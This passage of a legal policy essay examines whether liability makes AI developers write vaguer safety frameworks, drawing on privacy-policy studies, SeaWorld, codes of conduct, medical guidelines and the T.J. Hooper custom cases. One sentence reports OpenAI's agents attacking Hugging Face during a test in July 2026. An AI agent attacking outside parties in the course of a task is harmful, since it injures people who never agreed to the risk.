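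Other companies made promises that they didn't keep. Marotta-Wurgler studied 249 privacy policies from seven markets, including dating, gaming and cloud computing. Only 27 per cent claimed to follow any outside standard. The most common was the Safe Harbor, an agreement that let American companies receive Europeans' data if they met certain privacy requirements. The FTC could act against a company that claimed to follow it but didn't. Yet the policies of companies that made this claim met an average of only 30 per cent of the 19 requirements she checked, and the best met 58 per cent. The policies of companies that made no such claim met 18 per cent.

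These companies behaved like the cheating company in the worked example, and they had little reason to expect an FTC case against them. The FTC had brought 39 cases over the Safe Harbor, which a former commissioner said more than 4,500 companies had used. Even if each case had involved a different company, the FTC would have pursued fewer than one in a hundred.

### Did enforcement make the policies vague?

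*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) measured how vague privacy policies were under different rules. The researchers began with 15 policies from shopping, telecommunications and job sites, and sorted the vague terms into conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). Words of possibility made up 71 per cent of the vague terms.

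The researchers then asked people to compare pairs of statements, and used the answers to give each combination of terms a weight. A statement that combined "may" with a generalisation was weighted as about twice as vague as one that combined "may" with a condition. A policy's score is the average weight of its statements about collecting, keeping, sharing and using data, with clear statements counting as zero. They also scored the policies of five banks that used a model form written by federal regulators.

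| Policies | What the rules said about their content | Average vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Five banks | Regulators supplied optional wording | 0.52 |
| Five Safe Harbor members | The agreement listed what to cover | 1.20 |
| Ten other companies | No specific requirements | 1.47 (published as 1.36) |

The published average of 1.36 for the ten other companies appears to be a mistake. Their listed scores average 1.47, and 1.36 is the average for their statements about collecting data. Correcting this makes the difference between the groups slightly larger.

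The banks' policies were much clearer, but regulators had chosen the words. A bank that used the form could be sure of meeting its legal duty to give notice, so it had less to gain from hedging. Two of the five banks said nothing about how long they kept data, and the vagueness score doesn't count such omissions. The Safe Harbor is closer to SB 53, because it required companies to cover certain topics but left the wording to them. It seems to have made policies only a little clearer, though that difference is uncertain because four of the five members scored were job sites and the five scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.07.

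These results don't show that enforcement causes vagueness. The FTC could act against deceptive policies in both of the vaguer groups, so neither shows how companies write without that threat. Companies that joined the Safe Harbor made an additional promise that the FTC could enforce, yet their policies were, if anything, slightly clearer than those of nonmembers.

Reidenberg and colleagues suggest other reasons for vague wording. A policy may have to cover many situations, or its author may not know exactly what the company does with data. The company may also want to change its practices later without changing the policy. That last motive is hard to separate from fear of liability, because a company has more reason to want flexible wording if someone can punish it for departing from the text.

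Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Amos and colleagues found that the share of policies containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points from its lowest to its highest level, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22. They thought policies might be getting more ambiguous but called for more research. The median policy also grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, and a longer document is more likely to contain any given phrase. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, studied 56,416 different texts from 1996 to 2021 and found that they became longer and harder to read, especially when new privacy laws took effect. Such laws often require companies to disclose more, so the extra length may not be an attempt to avoid liability.

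AI developers have made their privacy policies slightly less vague since 2023. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of sentences with at least one vague word fell from 81 per cent in 2023 to 75 per cent in 2025. Regulators became more active during this period. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used people's data for training and gave them more control over it. But the French developer Mistral weakened one statement, replacing "best practices" for filtering personal data with "good practices". Tao and colleagues suggest that vague wording may come from the unpredictability of AI, differences between countries' laws, and how quickly products change.

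The closest evidence on enforcement comes from German companies' privacy policies. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has required companies to disclose how they use personal data and to do so in accessible language. A regulator can easily check whether a disclosure is there, but has to judge whether it is readable. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) found that German companies disclosed more but did not write more readably. A later version of the research, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026), reports that the policies became less readable on average.

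Enforcement seems to have limited the decline in readability. Ganglmair's slides on *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* show that readability fell less in industries where the British data regulator had been more active before the GDPR. If enforcement simply made companies write obscurely, readability would have fallen more in those industries. But the GDPR makes unclear writing itself a violation, and a rule that punishes only broken promises gives companies no such reason to be clear. The German result therefore suggests that the effect of enforcement depends on what the regulator punishes, and it doesn't refute Justice Mitchell's prediction.

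Customers may do little to discourage vagueness. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, gave large samples of Americans either vague or explicit extracts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Many people read the extracts closely, but those given explicit ones responded much like those given vague ones. With ordinary consumers, a specific promise may therefore earn a company little more than a vague one, a much smaller advantage than in the worked example.

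Firms probably make clearer promises when their customers care a great deal about the subject. Marotta-Wurgler found that the privacy policies of pornographic websites were about 800 words shorter than average and gave much clearer notice. They also met 68 per cent of the FTC's guidelines on sharing data, compared with 36 per cent across all markets. The FTC could punish these sites for deception too, but that didn't stop them from making clear promises that their customers wanted.

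This research doesn't show whether legal exposure made companies handle data less carefully, because the researchers compared documents rather than the same companies' conduct under different legal rules. Although privacy policies resemble safety frameworks in form, a vague sentence can go unnoticed among thousands of privacy policies, while watchdogs and journalists compare successive versions of the few leading AI frameworks. Those frameworks also mainly protect people who aren't customers, so AI developers may face less of the market pressure that led pornographic sites to make clear promises.

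### Precautions at work

Workplace safety law raises a related problem, because an employer's own precautions can help prove that it knew about a danger. The federal workplace safety act requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury, so the government must show that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard.

In February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum killed Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. SeaWorld already had special rules for working with Tilikum, who had been involved in another trainer's death in Canada in 1991, and it didn't let trainers swim with him. After the government cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to a recognised hazard, the company argued that its training and safety rules had made the work safe enough.

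A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). It reasoned that the precautions showed SeaWorld knew the whales were dangerous but didn't show the danger was gone. The court also considered managers' warnings and earlier incidents. SeaWorld's practices also helped the government show that keeping trainers at a distance was feasible, because the company had already done it with Tilikum. Winters had described both uses of company rules in 1959.

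Earlier courts had shared Justice Mitchell's worry about discouraging precautions, and a similar worry later led some states to protect companies' environmental self-audits. The federal commission that hears appeals against workplace safety citations has taken a middle position. It allows an employer's precautions, combined with other evidence, to help prove that the employer recognised a hazard.

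SeaWorld became more cautious after Brancheau's death. It stopped trainers from performing in the water with killer whales, and the government's order required physical barriers or a minimum distance during shows. This was one company's response to a death and an official order, so it doesn't show whether other employers quietly dropped precautions. They would have had little to gain, since a hazard can count as recognised if the rest of the industry knows about it, and removing a precaution makes an accident more likely. Employers also can't easily make their instructions vague, because workers need to know what to do.

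The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a developer installs filters to block help with biological weapons, an injured person can argue that the developer knew its model might give such help. Removing the filters would make the harm more likely and would hardly hide what the developer knew, because developers have discussed the danger in public for years. SeaWorld's experience is therefore a better guide to what a developer would do with its safeguards than with its published framework, which it could make vaguer without changing how it runs its models.

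### Codes of conduct

American securities law gives companies a clearer reason to prefer general wording. Investors can sue over a materially misleading statement, but courts usually treat a code of conduct as a set of aspirations, not a claim that everyone at the company is following it.

Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010, after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor found inaccurate expense reports. Investors sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while Hurd was breaking it. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017. It called the code inherently aspirational and worried that the investors' theory would turn almost any breach of a company's code into securities fraud. In 2019, another appeals court likewise dismissed claims over the health insurer Cigna's generic statements about complying with the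 law.

More specific statements have carried more risk. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its teams that monitored the environment around the clock, but not that serious pollution problems were continuing. In 2014, an appeals court let the investors' suit go ahead because the description could have led them to think the company was preventing such problems. But general wording isn't always safe. In litigation over corruption at Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, a court allowed claims over general statements about integrity, partly because the company had allegedly made them to reassure investors during the scandal.

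These decisions show what the law rewards, but not how companies have responded. A company might write a general code because its lawyers advised it to, or because the code has to apply to everyone from accountants to factory workers. Listed companies must also disclose whether they have an ethics code for their senior financial officers and explain why if they don't, so they can't easily go without one. A company also doesn't need to lower its standards to benefit from these rulings, since it can keep the public code general and give its staff detailed instructions privately.

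An AI developer can use similar wording. Anthropic, for example, describes the aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as goals, which makes it harder to claim that the company misled anyone by missing one. This wording would offer less protection to a developer that said a particular safeguard was working when it knew otherwise, which is close to what the investors alleged about JinkoSolar. It would also do little in a negligence case.

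## What do clinical practice guidelines show about standards written by the profession they bind?

A clinical practice guideline is a recommendation on how to diagnose or treat a condition, such as when to X-ray the neck of someone who was in a car crash. Doctors' own professional bodies write most guidelines, so a doctor facing a lawsuit can't rewrite one the way an AI developer can rewrite its framework. Medicine also offers better evidence than streetcars or privacy policies do, because researchers have gone through insurers' files to see how lawyers used guidelines, and several states have changed the law to protect doctors who follow them.

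### How a guideline enters a malpractice case

Mehlman, in *Medical Malpractice Guidelines as Safe Harbors*, dates the enthusiasm for guidelines to around 1990, when health costs were rising, medical practice varied widely for no good reason, and people worried about medical errors. By 1993 the United States had more than 1,300 guidelines, according to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress. Specialty societies, such as the American Society of Anesthesiologists, wrote many of them. Government agencies, health charities and insurers wrote others, and some hospitals had guidelines for their own staff. These groups mostly meant the guidelines as advice, though some health insurers had begun using them to decide what to pay for.

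Courts have traditionally given custom more weight in medical malpractice than in other negligence cases. A doctor who did what competent colleagues ordinarily do has usually met the standard of care. Jurors don't know what doctors ordinarily do, so each side calls an expert witness to tell them. GAO pointed out that the jury may then judge the doctor by the expert's personal habits. A guideline is a firmer reference point, but in most states at that time a lawyer could use one only alongside an expert's testimony.

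Courts in every US state now let experts discuss guidelines in malpractice cases, according to *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The patient's expert can use a guideline against the doctor by showing that the doctor departed from it. The doctor's expert can use it in the doctor's defense, or argue that it didn't suit this patient.

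### Which side used them

*Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims from 1990 to 1992 in the files of two malpractice insurers. Guidelines played a part in only 17 of them (about 7 per cent), as incriminating evidence in 12 and exculpating evidence in 4. The share for medicine as a whole was probably lower, because the sample included every claim in obstetrics and anaesthesia, which had well-established national guidelines, but only a random selection of the rest.

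The researchers also surveyed 960 malpractice lawyers, of whom 578 replied. The lawyers said guidelines were used to incriminate the defendant in 54 per cent of cases and to exculpate the defendant in about 23 per cent. They were presumably thinking only of cases in which a guideline came up, since guidelines appear in a far smaller share of the insurers' files.

These figures seem to support Justice Mitchell's fear that written rules mostly hurt the people who have them. But the lawyers also reported that a guideline favouring the doctor could persuade them not to sue. Unfiled claims don't appear in an insurer's files, so the count of 12 against 4 leaves out what may be the main way guidelines protect doctors.

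### Maine's experiment

In 1990, Maine tried to make that protection more dependable. Legislators believed that defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits, was driving up the cost of health care. The original bill would have made doctors and their hospitals immune from liability if they followed approved standards. The law that passed instead gave participating doctors an affirmative defence, meaning that they could defeat a claim by showing that they had followed the relevant guideline.

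A patient's lawyer could not cite a doctor's departure from the new guidelines unless the doctor had brought them up first. Smith (2011), in *Maine’s Medical Liability Demonstration Project*, thinks this provision was probably the main reason patients' lawyers opposed the bill. He was an officer of the Maine Medical Association, which helped create the project.

Committees made up mostly of doctors chose 19 guidelines (slightly more by some accounts) in anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. The state medical board turned them into regulations, and from 1 January 1992 a lawyer could use them to establish the standard of care without calling an expert. The project would go ahead in a specialty only if at least half of its doctors joined. All four met this threshold, and more than 400 doctors took part. The first bill had also included cardiologists, but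 they decided to stay out.

One of the guidelines listed the signs that justified a neck X-ray, and a doctor who followed it could skip the X-ray for patients without them. Emergency doctors routinely X-rayed crash victims who arrived strapped to a board, although research had found that a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs almost never has a fracture. GAO described a similar study of 1,500 skull X-rays. Doctors could have avoided 435 of them by X-raying only patients with certain symptoms, but would have missed one fracture. Doctors X-ray everyone because a patient whose fracture they miss could sue.

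Smith reports that no doctor used the guideline defence in a Maine court in eight years. Mello and Kachalia mention one claim from the first five years in which a doctor invoked a guideline, but it may never have reached a court. The legislature let the project expire.

The simplest explanation is that the guidelines covered very little. Emergency medicine had only two, one on neck X-rays and one on moving patients between hospitals. Smith guesses that all 19 together affected 1 or 2 per cent of medical practice, while Mello and Kachalia estimate 3 to 4 per cent. Lawsuits are rare for any one doctor, so few could have arisen in so small an area.

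The doctors' own lawyers also distrusted the defence. They warned from the start that a guideline broad enough for the whole profession to accept would be too broad to settle a particular case. They preferred to show the jury a thoughtful doctor using judgement, and worried that a checklist would make the doctor look like someone following a recipe. Nobody wanted to be the test case before the state's highest court. The lawyers also feared that patients would find a way to use the guidelines despite the statute's clear limits on their doing so. A leading malpractice insurer wrote to its doctors that it, too, had doubts about the protection. These doubts mattered because, as Smith observed in 1995, the insurer and the defence lawyer, not the doctor, decide whether to raise such a defence.

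The project may still have changed some treatment. An evaluation that Mello and Kachalia describe compared the practice of Maine's obstetricians with their earlier practice and with practice in Vermont and New Hampshire. Caesarean sections became less common among participating doctors' patients, but the decline was at least as large in the comparison groups. Participating doctors improved their adherence to the fetal distress guideline significantly more than the others did. They also kept better records of having followed the guidelines. But only one doctor in five reported changing anything because of the project, and many said they had already been following the guidelines. Only 38 per cent thought the project had made a malpractice claim less likely to hurt them.

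Other states had no more success. Florida offered obstetricians a similar defence for caesarean sections from 1994, but only a fifth of them joined, and four years later the evaluators knew of no case where it had been used. Minnesota passed a law in 1992 that made approved guidelines an absolute defence, but it didn't renew the programme and later barred lawyers from using guidelines from professional review committees as evidence.

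### What a safe harbour would have done in Oregon

Maine's project was too small to show how a broader law would affect lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) simulated the effect of such a law in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*. They worked out which of the Oregon malpractice claims closed between 2002 and 2009 would have ended differently if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines.

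Almost none of the claims would have changed in the doctor's favour. The published abstract gives the share as 1 per cent of 266 claims, while Mello and Kachalia give it as less than 1 per cent of 907. An account of the research on the medical website KevinMD (2014) puts the number at three claims, which would fit both percentages.

The larger sample shows why the number is so low. Even if every guideline in a national collection had qualified for the safe harbour, a guideline would have applied in only about 15 per cent of the claims, or roughly 136. Doctors had followed the guideline in about half of those. They had mostly won already, because following a recognised guideline is good evidence of competent care whether or not a statute gives it special force, so a safe harbour would have changed very few outcomes.

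The researchers also considered a law that let patients use the guidelines. Under that law, another 14 patients might have won compensation, so the guidelines would have helped more patients than doctors. Hyams and colleagues had found the same imbalance in the insurers' files. Both sets of files leave out people whose lawyers had advised them not to sue.

The largest number in the study is the 41 claims, about 4.5 per cent of the sample, in which the patient might have escaped harm if the doctor had followed an applicable guideline. In one type of case, a doctor failed to prescribe medicine to prevent blood clots for a patient at high risk of them. If legal protection persuaded more doctors to follow guidelines, it could do more good by preventing injuries than by changing verdicts. But a simulation based on old claims holds doctors' behaviour fixed, so it can't show how many of them the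 law would have persuaded, or whether medical societies would have rewritten the guidelines once following them gave doctors legal protection.

### Do doctors follow the legal standard?

Stronger evidence that doctors respond to the legal standard comes from statewide changes to that standard. American courts once compared a doctor with others in the same area, but over several decades many states replaced this local standard with a national one. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared how often doctors used various treatments and tests before and after the change. He estimated that the gap between a state's rate and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. A national standard gives doctors who do less than average a reason to do more, and lets those who do more cut back with less legal risk. Frakes found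 no change in patients' health.

Frakes and Jena (2016) then examined the quality of care in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* They found signs that care improved where the national standard was higher than local practice had been, and no evidence that it got worse where the standard was lower. This bears on the worry about self-set standards because it suggests that doctors did not provide worse care when the law would have allowed it. They had other reasons to treat patients well, much as Winters argued that railways had other reasons to keep their safety rules.

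The doctors in both studies were responding to what colleagues across the country did, not to a written standard, and no single doctor could change what those colleagues did. The results support the worked example's assumption that people adjust their precautions to the level courts require, but they don't show what happens when the people bound by a standard can also edit it.

### How much weight should a guideline have?

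Mello (2001) argued in *Of Swords and Shields* against making good guidelines binding on juries, which might seem sensible if doctors do respond to the legal standard. Malpractice law traditionally compared doctors with their colleagues, and research had found that many doctors did not follow guidelines. A guideline could therefore describe what its writers hoped doctors would do, and a court that treated it as the standard would hold a doctor to a practice that many competent colleagues had not adopted. Her argument resembles the Indiana court's reasoning about Wal-Mart's manual, that a written rule may require more than ordinary care.

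The Oregon claims can support either side of this argument. If doctors followed applicable guidelines only half the time, the guidelines were a poor description of custom, as Mello said. But claims files overrepresent cases in which something went wrong, so doctors in general probably followed them more often. And if patients were suffering avoidable blood clots, that is a reason to question whether the law should accept the custom.

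Avraham (2011), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, was more concerned about the people who write guidelines, who seldom pay when a guideline is bad. A specialty society may want to protect its members' incomes and keep them out of court, while an insurer may prefer cheaper treatment. Avraham proposed that private companies write guidelines and sell them to doctors and hospitals. Doctors who followed a guideline would be protected from liability, but the company would be liable if it had written the guideline carelessly. The company would then have to weigh its customers' wish for a lax standard against the damages it might have to pay.

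Courts have rarely held standard-setters liable under existing law. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against an association that set standards for blood banks. The association had not recommended a screening test that might have kept infected blood from a man who caught HIV through a transfusion. The decision gives standard-setters a reason to be careful, but it could also make them reluctant to issue standards.

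The American Law Institute took a middle position when it approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. The restatement defines reasonable care as what similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. Custom remains important, but a jury can find that a common practice wasn't good enough. Guidelines can help either side show what competent care is, but they don't settle the question by themselves. The institute can't bind any court, so states will decide whether to adopt this approach.

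### Did lawsuits make the guidelines weaker?

Mello and Kachalia expect that medical societies might "water down" guidelines to protect doctors if the societies knew that doctors could use the guidelines as safe harbours. This is a prediction, because too few states had tried safe harbours for anyone to observe the effect.

Whether authors would prefer vague wording depends on who can use the guideline. If patients can use it, authors have a reason to write "consider an X-ray", because it is hard to prove that a doctor didn't consider one. If only doctors can use it, vague wording is a drawback, because doctors have to show that they complied. The best guideline for doctors would then be clear and easy to satisfy.

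Maine's guidelines fit the second description, at least in part. The committee chairs told GAO that guidelines had to be easy to use and that doctors had to be able to show easily that they had followed them. Most were only a few pages long. The committees avoided anything that called for expensive technology or for techniques that only the largest hospitals needed. They also had a legitimate reason to do so, since the guidelines had to work in small rural hospitals too. They took most of the guidelines from national societies, which had written them before Maine gave them legal force. Maine is therefore an example of a profession choosing standards that nearly all its members could meet, but not of one lowering its standards to escape lawsuits.

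Disclaimers are more common. The American Academy of Pediatrics, for example, routinely adds a note that its recommendations are not a standard of medical care. The reason might well be legal, but it might also be medical, because a recommendation that suits most children will be wrong for some. The note offers limited protection, since an expert can still cite the recommendation in court. It does less harm than replacing a clear instruction with "as appropriate", because it leaves the medical advice as specific as before.

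In one case from anaesthesia, lawsuits had the opposite effect. Malpractice losses in the specialty were high, and between 1983 and 1985 Harvard's teaching hospitals wrote guidelines for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, aiming to reduce lawsuits by preventing the mistakes that led to them. GAO reports that a former vice president of Harvard's Risk Management Foundation said claims appeared to fall at about the time the hospitals adopted the guidelines. Other things in anaesthesia were changing too, so the timing doesn't prove that the guidelines were responsible. But the hospitals clearly responded to legal exposure by writing down more definite precautions, even though patients could later use these against them.

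The hospitals had good reason to do this because they knew which errors caused the injuries, could catch those errors, and would benefit directly if claims fell. A specialty society that writes a guideline for thousands of doctors gets much less of the saving, which is part of Avraham's point about incentives.

### From doctors to AI developers

An AI developer is more like the Harvard hospitals than like a specialty society, because it writes the standard and may have to pay if the standard is bad. It therefore has a stronger reason than a society does to write precautions that work, but also to leave out precautions it might fail to take. The lack of evidence that medical societies have diluted their guidelines is only mildly reassuring about AI frameworks, because the doctors who write guidelines are seldom the ones on trial.

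Patients are also better placed to sue than most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm. A patient knows who provided the treatment, can obtain the medical records and has a doctor who plainly owes a duty of care. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may have none of these advantages. If suits are that hard to bring, a developer faces less pressure both to write good precautions and to delete promises from its framework.

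Medicine also produces enough injuries to study. Harvard's anaesthetists could learn from repeated mistakes, and Frakes could compare states over many years. AI developers write their frameworks mainly for disasters that may never happen, so there may be no series of accidents to show whether a threshold was set correctly. A court would have to judge the framework after a single catastrophe, without research like the neck X-ray studies to guide it.

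Because such disasters are rare, a legal defence would also be hard to test. In Maine, lawyers distrusted a defence that no court had interpreted, and in eight years no case resolved their doubts. Lawyers for an AI developer could wait much longer for a ruling. They might accept a new defence more readily than Maine's lawyers did, because they have no long record of winning with traditional arguments and the possible damages are far larger. But if they shared the Maine lawyers' doubts, they could advise the developer to keep its promises modest, even under a statute meant to make ambitious promises safe.

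## Does a standard based on industry custom hold safety back or push it up?

An AI developer that promises little on its lawyers' advice may still be judged against its competitors' promises. Suppose four of the five leading developers commit to having outside experts attack each new model for two weeks before release, and all four do it. The fifth has never mentioned such a test. If its model causes harm that the test would have prevented, the injured person's lawyer can point to the other four as evidence of industry custom and argue that a careful company would have run the test, even though the fifth developer broke no promise.

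A company can rewrite its own safety framework but can't change an industry custom alone, so custom looks like a safer basis for a legal standard. But customs don't necessarily settle at the right level of safety, and a 1932 decision about two tugboats is still the subject of argument among lawyers and economists on this question.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

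A radio weather report would have warned the captains in time. Their employer supplied no radios, and the captains' own sets were broken, according to Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*. Four other tugs on the same route had working radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs' *The T J Hooper*.

In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because they lacked radios, even though he didn't think tug owners generally supplied them. In the passage that Gibson quotes, Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what people ordinarily do, but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide in the end what care requires. Under this rule, an AI developer can't escape liability for not running a particular test just by showing that none of its rivals runs it either.

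The tug industry was probably not lagging. According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge found that radio use was almost universal. Hand discounted the captains' own radios, but *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) reports that scholars who later reviewed the record concluded that at least 90 per cent of East Coast tugs had radios. If they were right, this owner had fallen behind most of the industry.

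Gibson describes a similar problem in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Washington's highest court held an eye doctor liable for not giving a younger patient a glaucoma test, although experts had testified that the profession didn't test people that young. Later research indicated that many eye doctors already did. Courts could make the same mistake about AI developers, whose practices are harder to observe. If four developers ran a test without disclosing it, a court relying on their frameworks might think nobody ran it.

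### Customers and strangers

William Landes and Richard Posner criticised Hand's reasoning in their 1987 book on the economics of tort law. As Hemel explains, they argued that if a safety device is worth much more to customers than it costs, it is hard to see why the industry wouldn't already use it. A tug owner could install a radio, charge more for towing and keep some of the gain. The argument fits this case because the owner of the lost barges was a customer and sued under its towing contract.

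Posner was also a federal judge, and in 1993 he decided a barge case of his own. In April 1988, a National Marine barge broke loose from a dock on a Chicago canal, almost five days after a tug had moored it there. It hit another dock and two boats, causing about $100,000 in damage. By custom, the barge's owner ties it up securely and the dock's operator inspects the ropes from time to time. This dock's operator, Transport Distributors, received a barge only about once a year and had no employee who could inspect one. The trial judge blamed both companies, and both appealed.

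In *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, Posner (1993) distinguished between a company's customers and strangers it might hurt. Customers can go elsewhere or insist on a lower price if a company endangers them, so the market pushes the industry towards the precautions they would be willing to pay for. The owners of the damaged boats, who had no dealings with either company, had no such influence. An industry may settle on too little care for strangers like them, because only liability makes it take their losses into account. Posner therefore thought Hand's rule was plainly right for strangers, but he told the trial judge to concentrate on custom when dividing the blame between the two companies, which were linked through their customers' contracts.

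The decision also shows how custom can bind a company that has made no explicit promise. Transport Distributors had no written contract with National Marine. But in Posner's view, it implied that it followed the custom of the trade by running a dock for barges, and National Marine could rely on that unless told otherwise. An AI developer that sells to businesses might be in the same position. If developers customarily test for a certain weakness, one that skips the test would be wise to tell its customers.

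Posner's distinction supports some reliance on custom when a bank buys an AI model, since the bank can ask about testing and negotiate over it. It supports less reliance for ordinary users, who seldom know enough about the risks to bargain over them, and almost none for a patient who dies after a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the boat owners when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, because it had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Safety frameworks mainly concern harm to strangers, for whom the economic case for trusting custom is weakest.

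An industry custom that does little to protect strangers can still be useful evidence against a developer. If an industry with little reason to protect strangers has still adopted a precaution, a company that omits it looks especially careless. Following the custom is much weaker evidence that a company was careful. The drawback of treating custom this way is that developers would have something to lose from allowing one to form, and little to gain.

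Custom can also fall short when the people at risk are customers, because a single firm may not gain enough to pay for research into which precautions work. In Hemel's example, a tug without a radio loses 10 on average through accidents. A radio costs 7 and will cut the loss to either 1 or 9, with equal probability. The expected saving is only 5, so the owner doesn't buy one. A study costing 2 would settle how effective radios are. The owner would then face a cost of 8 if radios work well and he buys one, or 10 if they don't and he goes without. Including the study, his total would average 11, which is more than the 10 he loses by doing nothing. Yet the study's findings would save every owner 1 on average, so an industry with three or more such owners would gain from a study that none of them will buy alone.

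Research on AI safety tests has the same problem when the results are easy to copy, though Anthropic still paid for its randomised trial on biological weapons. Hemel responds that lawsuits produce some of the missing knowledge, because both sides have a reason to investigate after an accident. For the disasters that safety frameworks deal with, knowledge gained after the accident would come very late.

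### Rival predictions

Richard Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, was among those who thought Hand had misread the record. He defended custom, arguing that people who deal with each other repeatedly have good reasons to work out sensible practices, while a judge knows less and has less at stake. According to Gibson, Epstein also warned that an active legal system stops customs from emerging. His point about judges' knowledge applies to AI, where few outsiders understand the tests. But he was defending custom in disputes between people who had chosen to deal with each other, so his argument gives little support to a developer whose model injures a stranger.

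Other scholars doubted that customs are efficient even within a group. Eric Posner argued in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) that groups often lack information, that their norms adapt too slowly when conditions change, and that a norm can benefit a group's members while harming outsiders. AI developers seem prone to all three problems. The legal scholar Steven Hetcher used game theory to show how a group can get stuck with an unsafe custom because no member gains by being the only one to abandon it.

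Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that custom also penalises people who invent better precautions. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who finds a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries. The usual method injures 5 per cent of patients and hers injures 2 per cent, at the same cost, so among 1,000 patients hers would cause 20 injuries instead of 50. But doctors who use the usual method may win every lawsuit over the injuries it causes, because they followed custom. Jane may have to compensate every patient her method injures, so she might well keep it to herself.

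The example assumes that following custom is almost a complete defence, which is closer to traditional malpractice law than to ordinary negligence. Under ordinary negligence, Jane could try to show the jury that her method is safer. The argument also applies only to someone who replaces a customary precaution. A tug owner who added a radio was not departing from any safety custom, and an AI developer that ran a new test alongside the usual ones wouldn't be either. But AI tests become outdated quickly, and a developer might keep running a useless one because dropping it would look bad in court. Parchomovsky and Stein suggest either ending custom's special status or giving good innovations the same status, and either change would help an AI developer with a better test.

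Gibson's example of cautious doctors, who keep ordering extra tests until those tests become the legal standard, suggests that custom will push care up. But he recognises that custom can also push it down. He imagines a speed limit that is continually reset to the average speed of cars over the previous 24 hours. If fines are high, enforcement is erratic and drivers lose little by going slowly, they stay below the limit to be safe, and it keeps falling. If fines are rare and drivers are in a hurry, it keeps rising. When drivers differ enough from one another, it may do neither.

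A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan bears little of the cost. Some precautions also cost AI developers little, such as running one more automated test overnight. Others, such as delaying a launch by a month, are very expensive, and an injured stranger may never be able to prove that the delay would have prevented the harm. Gibson's reasoning therefore suggests that a standard based on custom could increase the use of cheap precautions and reduce the use of expensive ones. Both effects should be weaker where courts follow Hand and treat custom as only one kind of evidence.

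### When courts enforce a favour

Lisa Bernstein, a law professor, published a 1996 study of how American grain merchants settle disputes through their trade association. Courts applying commercial law are supposed to interpret contracts in light of how traders ordinarily behave, but the merchants' arbitrators mostly stuck to the written contract and the association's rules. Bernstein concluded that merchants follow one set of norms while they want a relationship to continue, and want a stricter set to apply once it has broken down. For example, a buyer may overlook a good supplier's late delivery but still want the right to insist on the date if they fall out.

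In *The Tentative Case Against Flexibility in Commercial Law* (1999), Omri Ben-Shahar considered what happens if a court ignores that difference. If a judge decides that a buyer who accepted several late deliveries has agreed to a looser schedule, other buyers will learn to complain the first time a delivery is late. The judge is trying to respect the parties' cooperation, but the ruling makes cooperating risky. This argument is close to Justice Mitchell's in *Fonda*, but it concerns habits instead of written rules.

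AI developers also do more than they have to, as when Anthropic shared confidential data with METR. If courts treated such access as a customary duty, developers might show reviewers only what their contracts require. They might also hesitate to help a rival's safety team informally if that help could later look like an industry standard.

The comparison is limited because merchants can write down which rules they want a court to apply, while the victim of a cyberattack has no contract with the developer. A developer that skips a precaution also puts other people at risk, whereas a buyer who forgives a late delivery gives up something of his own. Bernstein's evidence concerns the rules merchants chose for their disputes, and it doesn't show that they stopped doing each other favours when courts made those favours binding. The two arguments are a reason to be cautious about turning voluntary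 cooperation with reviewers into a legal duty, but they give little reason to ignore a safety custom that protects strangers.

### Why the number of firms matters

One of five leading AI developers has much more influence over industry custom than a driver on a busy road has over the average speed. This weakens the developer's reason to keep up with the others, because falling behind also lowers the standard it is judged against.

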